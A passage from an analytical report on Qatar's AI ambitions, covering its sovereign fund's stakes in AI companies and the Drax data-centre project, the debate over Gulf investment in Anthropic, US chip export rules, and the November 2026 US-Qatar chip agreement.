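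SambaNova, an American company, makes chips and systems for running AI models. Al-Arab's *قطر للاستثمار يشارك في جولة التمويل لشركة SambaNova* (2026) reported that SambaNova's valuation rose from $2 billion to $11 billion in the four months between its two funding rounds. QIA took part in both, so the shares it bought in February have gained a lot of value on paper. It also holds shares in Ayar Labs, which develops optical links between chips, and in the data company Databricks, according to Darasha.

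### The $500 billion pledge

Most of these investments count towards Al Sowaidi's May 2025 pledge to invest an additional $500 billion in the United States over ten years. He expected QIA to double its annual US spending from the level of the previous five or six years, and to more than double it in some years, according to Gulf News' *Qatar's wealth fund sees US spend doubling after $500 billion pledge*.

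The pledge was almost as large as the fund, which had $524 billion at the time, and works out at $50 billion a year. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that Qatar's expansion of gas production was expected to bring the state about $30 billion a year in extra revenue. Even if QIA received all of that and invested it in America, it would need another $20 billion a year from selling assets or reinvesting its returns. Then Iran attacked Qatar's energy infrastructure during the 2026 war, and Qatar could not ship its gas. People familiar with the matter told Advisor Perspectives that the conflict had made a large surplus for the fund less likely.

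QIA is still investing. Hancock (2026) found that the five biggest-spending Gulf funds, from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, spent almost $26 billion between March and May 2026, mostly in developed markets. Bloomberg Law saw the September 2025 deals as a sign that QIA was fulfilling its pledge quickly. That may be right, but the $1 billion disclosed for Blue Owl is only 0.2% of the amount pledged.

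Official American figures for Qatari investment are even harder to use. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that often criticises Qatar, noted that the White House announced a $1.2 trillion "economic commitment" from the country, but the White House fact sheet identified $243.5 billion of deals, at various stages of negotiation. President Trump later spoke of $5.1 trillion.

### Qai and its project in England

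Qai is a different sort of investment because QIA created and controls it. In *Qatar launches Qai, Fanar 2.0 platform at World Summit AI*, Johnson (2025) reported that Qai launched in Doha in December 2025. Qai deploys AI chips in Qatar and also invests abroad.

Its main partner is Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. The two companies announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in December 2025. The $20 billion is a target for the whole venture, and neither partner appears to have published how much each will contribute or what they have spent so far.

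The venture's British project, announced in November 2026, is a data centre on the estate of Drax Power Station in North Yorkshire, Britain's largest power station. The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) presented it as an expansion of Qai's presence in the United Kingdom. Drax's partners in developing and operating the site are Brookfield and Radiant, Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, according to Biomass Magazine's *Drax, Brookfield, Radiant and Qai announce £20 billion partnership*. Qai's role is to provide capital through its joint venture with Brookfield, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026).

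According to a summary of Drax's *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*, the first phase would cost £2.5 billion, have a capacity of up to 100 megawatts and open in early 2028. The second would add 500 megawatts between 2028 and 2031, and later expansion would take the site above one gigawatt. Brookfield estimates that total investment could exceed £20 billion. That is plausible, since a gigawatt at the first phase's cost per megawatt would come to £25 billion. Brookfield's estimate is also more than the joint venture's entire $20 billion, so other investors or lenders would have to pay for much of the site.

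Even the first phase still needs planning permission, regulatory and network approvals, a major tenant and a final decision to invest. Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, sounded pleased just to have entered the business: "This gets us into the data center space," he said (Stan, 2026, *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station*).

The Stop Burning Trees Coalition also opposes the project because Drax burns wood pellets. In Action Network's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, the coalition asks supporters to press Qai and its partners to withdraw. It cites an analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that found the data centre would require 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and release an additional 8.6 million tonnes of carbon. Drax regards wood as renewable because forests grow back. For Qai, the dispute adds a risk to a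 project that does not yet have its permits.

### The argument over Gulf money

In July 2025, less than two months before QIA first invested in Anthropic, Wired obtained a message from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to his staff. He wrote that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich "dictators". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without it.

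This was a change of position for Anthropic, which had refused Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Kurko (2025) in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Amodei had also argued in a 2024 essay that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic Saying It's*, Tangermann treated the message as a betrayal of the company's ethical image.

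Amodei argued that the investments would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so investors would gain no leverage. But he recognised that a company hoping an investor will return for the next round has a reason to keep that investor happy, even if the investor has no votes. He also worried that the largest sums might come with other conditions.

QIA returned twice, so the situation Amodei described did arise, but no public evidence shows that QIA used it to ask for anything. The share sale has probably weakened this kind of leverage, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, according to Zinner, and can now raise money from any investor in the market.

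The human rights objection applies even when an investor has little leverage. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticised Anthropic for accepting money from MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, while warning about authoritarian AI. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the outlet that the investment made the company's anti-authoritarian arguments look like "a cynical policy position". Some of this criticism applies equally to Qatar, which also has an unelected ruler and bans political parties. The most serious charges are harder to apply to Qatar because they concern MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security chief and whom researchers have linked to the hacking of dissidents' phones. The article makes no similar charges against QIA, and it accepts that MGX's stake is probably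 small and its influence limited.

Critics of Qatar have tended to focus on its foreign policy. During the war between Israel and Hamas, Mascarenhas and Victor reported that Qatar's ties to Hamas might hamper its technology investments. The later funding rounds suggest that these ties did not hamper the investments much.

Neither Anthropic nor QIA has directly answered the human rights objection. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company believes in "sharing the benefits of AI" and serves the Middle East commercially under its usage policy, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It*. Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept. QIA describes itself as a source of "patient capital", and its statements do not mention rights. Amodei was franker in his message, where he conceded that the money will enrich such governments and argued that the company needs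 it anyway.

### What Qatar has gained

The clearest gain is financial, though it exists only on paper until QIA sells. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX put its unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion at the first day's closing price. That figure is a poor guide to QIA's gain, because MGX co-led the February round and also bought shares in the public offering.

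There is little sign that the stakes are bringing technology to Qatar. QIA's statements on Anthropic mention no research centre in Doha, no training for Qataris and no special access to Claude. The Drax project would create its jobs and computing capacity in Yorkshire. The investments do little for the 2019 strategy's aim of producing AI in Qatar, though this is not a failure for a fund whose purpose is to save for future generations.

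Influence is harder to judge. FDD's memo cited an editorial board's worry that an American president indebted to Qatari royals would feel obliged to take the emir's calls, but the debt was for a jet Qatar had given Trump, not shares in an AI company. Washington approved large chip exports to Qatar in November 2026, eighteen months after the $500 billion pledge. The pledge may have helped, but the timing alone cannot show that it did, much less that QIA's stakes in particular companies made a difference.

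QIA has made some effort to connect its investments to the region. In May 2026 it agreed to invest $500 million with General Atlantic, an American private equity firm, according to Semafor. The deal includes helping portfolio companies expand in the Middle East. At a technology conference in Doha in November, the prime minister promoted government incentives for specialists and companies, including a $3 billion venture capital fund and a ten-year residency scheme, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar pitches long-term tech partnerships* (2026). The residency scheme resembles the 2019 strategy's most concrete proposal on talent.

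## How is Qatar getting data centres and chips, and where does it stand in AI diplomacy?

Qatar's domestic computing power comes from two American cloud companies, the local data-centre operator MEEZA and, since October 2026, Qai. Shipping the most powerful AI chips to Qatar requires American approval, so the country's data-centre plans depend heavily on its relations with Washington.

### What is running, and what is only signed

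Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. Microsoft (2022) announced on 31 August 2022 that it was the first of these to open data centres in Qatar, and MCIT (2022) presented the launch as a partnership. Qatar got Microsoft data centres before some larger neighbours. Microsoft expected its Saudi data centres to become available only in 2026, and in Kuwait it had announced an intention to build but nothing further.

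Google opened its Doha cloud region in 2023. *Localised infrastructure boosts Qatar’s digital sovereignty agenda, says expert* (Alagos, 2026) quotes Alex Rutter, a Google Cloud executive, as saying that the company had installed AI accelerators in Qatar so that customers could process data without sending it abroad. Data centres reserved entirely for Qatar were still a goal. MCIT is a keen partner of Google, and the ministry's new laboratory for testing AI projects connects directly to Gemini Enterprise, according to *Qatar accelerates shift to autonomous AI across public, private sectors* (Alagos, 2026).

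MEEZA runs five data centres. On 2 December 2026 it announced that it would lease 3.6 megawatts of capacity to an unnamed hyperscaler for QAR 444 million (about $122 million), according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. Operators measure capacity in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a building can run. Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of about 14.3 kilowatts for its DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell chips. At that draw, 3.6 megawatts could run about 250 servers, or 2,000 chips.

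Qai is installing its first chips in one of MEEZA's buildings. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (October 2026) described this as an initial deployment and did not say how many chips it involved. Qai's chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, said that MEEZA had enabled the company to install "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests the building limited Qai's choice of chips.

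Other plans are further from operation. Companies and public bodies signed 13 or 14 agreements, some on cloud infrastructure, at the December 2025 summit in Doha. MCIT's *World Summit AI–Qatar 2025 Concludes with Major Global Participation* (2025) gives both totals.

| Stage | What | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Microsoft and Google cloud regions | Not disclosed |
| Running | QCRI's chips for Fanar | 256 chips |
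| Being installed in October 2026 | Qai's first chips at MEEZA | Not disclosed |
| Contract announced in December 2026 | MEEZA's lease to a hyperscaler | 3.6 megawatts |
| Permitted through 2028 | Chip imports under the US agreement | Up to 300,000 chips |

The Compute Institute ranked Qatar first among 39 jurisdictions for competitiveness in hosting large-scale AI, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar tops Compute Institute Index for AI infrastructure competitiveness* (2026). The index assesses how attractive a place is as a host, so a country can come first without having much computing power.

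Cheap energy may give Qatar only a limited advantage in hosting data centres. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper, uses a trade model of 85 countries to show that the cost of producing computing power varies by only 12–20% between them, because most of the cost is hardware, which has a world price. Lokshin finds that buyers' trust matters more, and that it depends partly on stable regulation and political alignment with the buyer's country. The paper is mainly about developing countries, but if its findings apply to Qatar, good relations with the United States could matter more to its data centres than cheap gas.

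### Why the chips need American approval

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters to get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Qatar, and to most of the Middle East, since October 2023. The US government feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The bureau is concerned that such chips can train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

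A Chinese company can also rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays in Doha. On 16 November 2026 the bureau announced a rule meant to close this gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. These data centres now need a licence and must investigate who owns their customers.

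If a Chinese firm wanted to train a large model on Qai's chips, Qai would first have to find out who ultimately owned the firm and get a licence. It would not need this licence to let a Chinese online shop use the chips only to recommend products to its customers, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

This prevents Qatar from freely selling China the computing power that its new data centres will produce. Qatar can still sell gas to China, which buys it under 27-year contracts, and QCRI can keep using Alibaba's open-weight models.

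### The agreement of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal includes strict rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking customers' identities, and the department will monitor compliance. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses as its term for AI in general, so references to US-Qatari cooperation in "superintelligence" may mean only ordinary AI.

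The numbers are upper limits, and the deal does not require anyone to buy 300,000 chips. The announcement names no chip model or American operator. Morningstar overstates the deal by calling it an "order".

Even so, the ceilings are very high by Qatari standards. Qai's share alone is about 390 times the 256 chips on which QCRI trained Fanar 2.0. The continual pre-training of Fanar-27B took about 75,000 chip-hours. 100,000 chips of the same speed could do that in 45 minutes if the work could be divided perfectly among them, which no real training run allows. Just a few per cent of Qai's allowance would still make it much easier for QCRI to train Fanar 3.0 from scratch. The announcement doesn't reserve any chips for QCRI, so it would presumably have to rent them from Qai or make some other arrangement.

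The chips would also need a lot of electricity. At eight chips per server, 300,000 chips would fill 37,500 of Nvidia's DGX B200 servers, which would draw about 536 megawatts at 14.3 kilowatts each. This rough estimate leaves out cooling, which takes a good deal of power in Qatar's climate, and newer chips may draw more. For comparison, IDCA's *Global Data Center Report* (2026) puts all the data centres in the United Kingdom at 2,000 megawatts. Qatar would need about 150 times the capacity that MEEZA has just leased, within about two years. A lack of buildings and power connections could easily limit Qatar's imports before the American ceiling does.

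American companies would run up to two thirds of the chips and, within the rules, choose the customers for that share. This would bring computing power to Qatar, but it would not be sovereign AI, which a state can run without foreign providers. Only Qai's share could qualify as sovereign, and Qai would still depend on American hardware and follow American rules about its customers.

Commerce values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 a chip, so the estimate may include servers and networking equipment. At that price, Qai's share would cost nearly $7 billion.

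### Why the UAE got better terms

Morningstar compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 each that Washington approved for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. The difference is smaller for Qatar's own company, Qai, whose ceiling is just under three times 35,000. The comparison is also out of date for the UAE, which has since obtained something better than a higher ceiling.

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category for close allies, allowing the UAE's government and approved companies to receive AI chips without a licence. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, lists the Emirati companies G42, Core42 and MGX among the beneficiaries, along with American companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The UAE is the group's first Arab member, according to Ata in *Major US boost for UAE*. Saudi Arabia and Israel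 are not members.

An approved Emirati company can order chips when it needs them, while Qai can order only up to a limit. The US government's commitment to Qatar runs only through 2028, after which Qatar may have to negotiate again.

The US Commerce Department's reasons for favouring the UAE suggest why Qatar did not get the same treatment. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), the department cited decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, including Hamas, and the UAE's "key role" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Qatar hosts a major American air base, but it also mediates with Iran and Hamas, for which the US government regularly thanks it. A mediator has to stay on speaking terms with both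 sides, so it is hard for Qatar to claim a record like the UAE's of working against Iran and its allies.

### From Trump's visit to Pax Silica

Commerce presents the chip agreement as a follow-up to the economic deal President Trump made in Doha in May 2025. AI played little part in that deal. The *Joint Statement on the Seventh Qatar-United States Strategic Dialogue* (2025), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists $96 billion for Boeing aircraft, $97 billion for projects with the engineering company Parsons, $8.5 billion for energy infrastructure and $1 billion for quantum computing, but does not mention AI chips. The UAE, by contrast, signed a framework for AI cooperation with the United States the same year.

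On 12 January 2026, Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US State Department initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI needs. Qatar was the eighth signatory, after countries including Australia, Japan and Israel, according to PSU Connect's *Qatar Joins Pax Silica to Secure AI and Global Supply Chains*. Israel's presence is striking because Qatar has no diplomatic relations with it, and Israel had bombed Doha four months earlier. Jacob Helberg, who signed for the United States, said that capabilities rather than traditional alignments define the group, according to Qatar News Agency's *Qatar, US Sign Pax Silica Declaration*.

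Helberg also praised Qatar's transformation from an energy supplier into a computing hub. That was premature, since Qai did not begin installing chips with MEEZA until the autumn. The Qatari Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026) more cautiously describes becoming a hub as an ambition. The ministry expects the initiative to bring partnerships in semiconductors, advanced computing and cybersecurity. The 2019 strategy had proposed a quite different alliance, in which small countries would pool their data.

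Qatar also joined a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in June. Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry describes it as a statement between Qatar and the United States. However, the UAE joined 35 countries in what appears to be the same text, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, so the statement is weak evidence of special treatment for Qatar.

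The chip agreement is stronger evidence. Commerce announced it the day Qatar's prime minister met the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, for the eighth US-Qatar Strategic Dialogue. The two countries also signed an AI partnership at the dialogue. It aims to ease access to advanced technology, encourage investment in both directions and strengthen ties between companies, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026).

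Pax Silica has also brought Qatar into the same group as the UAE, which cut off relations with Qatar from 2017 to 2021 along with Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt. Qatari and Emirati ministers met at the June summit, and a joint committee has since promised closer cooperation in general terms. The two countries still compete for the same American companies and chips.

### What Qatar has said about AI safety

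Qatar has said much less about the dangers of AI than about its opportunities. Its clearest official statement on the dangers is a March 2024 joint statement from its Strategic Dialogue with the United States, in which the two countries recognised an "urgent need for common-sense guardrails" so that AI would be safe, secure and trustworthy. According to the statement, this was the first such dialogue with a country in the region to include high-level consultations on emerging technology.

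It is hard to know how much of this was Qatar's own view. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" was the Biden administration's standard phrase for AI policy, and Qatar's December 2025 joint statement with the Trump administration does not mention AI risks. Qatar seems to have accepted each administration's language, as might be expected of a small state that depends on American protection.

Qatar did not sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, although 28 other countries did, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It did take part in adopting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all members supported, and the UN General Assembly's resolution on trustworthy AI, which was adopted without a vote in March 2024. Joining agreements that nearly every country accepts commits Qatar to little and reveals little about its priorities.

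### Diversion, dependence and war

Some American experts want tighter limits on chip sales abroad because hostile states might buy or divert the chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals with Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and that some of the chips may have reached China.

The Commerce Department responds that the Qatari agreement has strict security rules and that American companies will operate most of the data centres' chips if Qatar uses its full allowance. The second safeguard is probably better, because those companies have a great deal to lose at home. The rules are harder to judge because the announcement lists the subjects they cover but not their terms. The November rule leaves Qatar off a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion, but this does not help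 Qatar much. The list adds licence requirements for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and exporters to Qatar already needed licences.

A broader objection is that chips are scarce, so a large shipment to a Gulf monarchy could mean fewer for democracies. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The US Commerce Department takes the opposite view, that exports to the Gulf secure American leadership in AI.

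For Qatar, the more serious problem is dependence on Washington. If a future administration stopped issuing licences, the chips already in Doha would keep working, but Qai could not easily replace them as they aged. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. Qatar could turn to Chinese chips, but these are less powerful, and buying them in quantity might endanger its access to American ones. Like most countries, Qatar depends on American chip designs, so a model like Fanar can be sovereign only as long as the United States allows Qatar the hardware.

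A more immediate danger is military attack. During the 2026 war, Iran attacked Qatar's energy infrastructure even though Trump had signed an executive order in September 2025 assuring the country's security. Large data centres would be similarly exposed because they cannot be moved. Qatar's power stations run almost entirely on gas, so an attack on the gas supply could shut down a data centre that had not itself been hit. Heavy equipment such as transformers normally reaches Qatar by sea through the Strait of Hormuz.

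Cloud companies usually protect customers from such losses by keeping copies of their data in another country, but Qatar wants to keep sensitive data inside its borders. Google offers some customers an arrangement that covers data centres in more than one country, though a ministry that stores everything in Qatar would give up that protection.

The official response has been mostly military. At the November dialogue, the two governments discussed improving air and missile defence for Qatar's critical infrastructure and reaffirmed their support for free passage through Hormuz, according to Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026).

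The war also hurt the state's finances by stopping gas shipments, just before Qatar had to start paying for the chips in its allowance. But $7 billion for Qai's share would be little more than 1% of what QIA manages, so lost gas income is more likely to delay the purchases than to rule them out. Companies have kept signing contracts since the attacks, such as MEEZA's December lease. That lease is for only 3.6 megawatts, though, and no American company has yet said publicly that it will put tens of thousands of chips within range of Iranian missiles.
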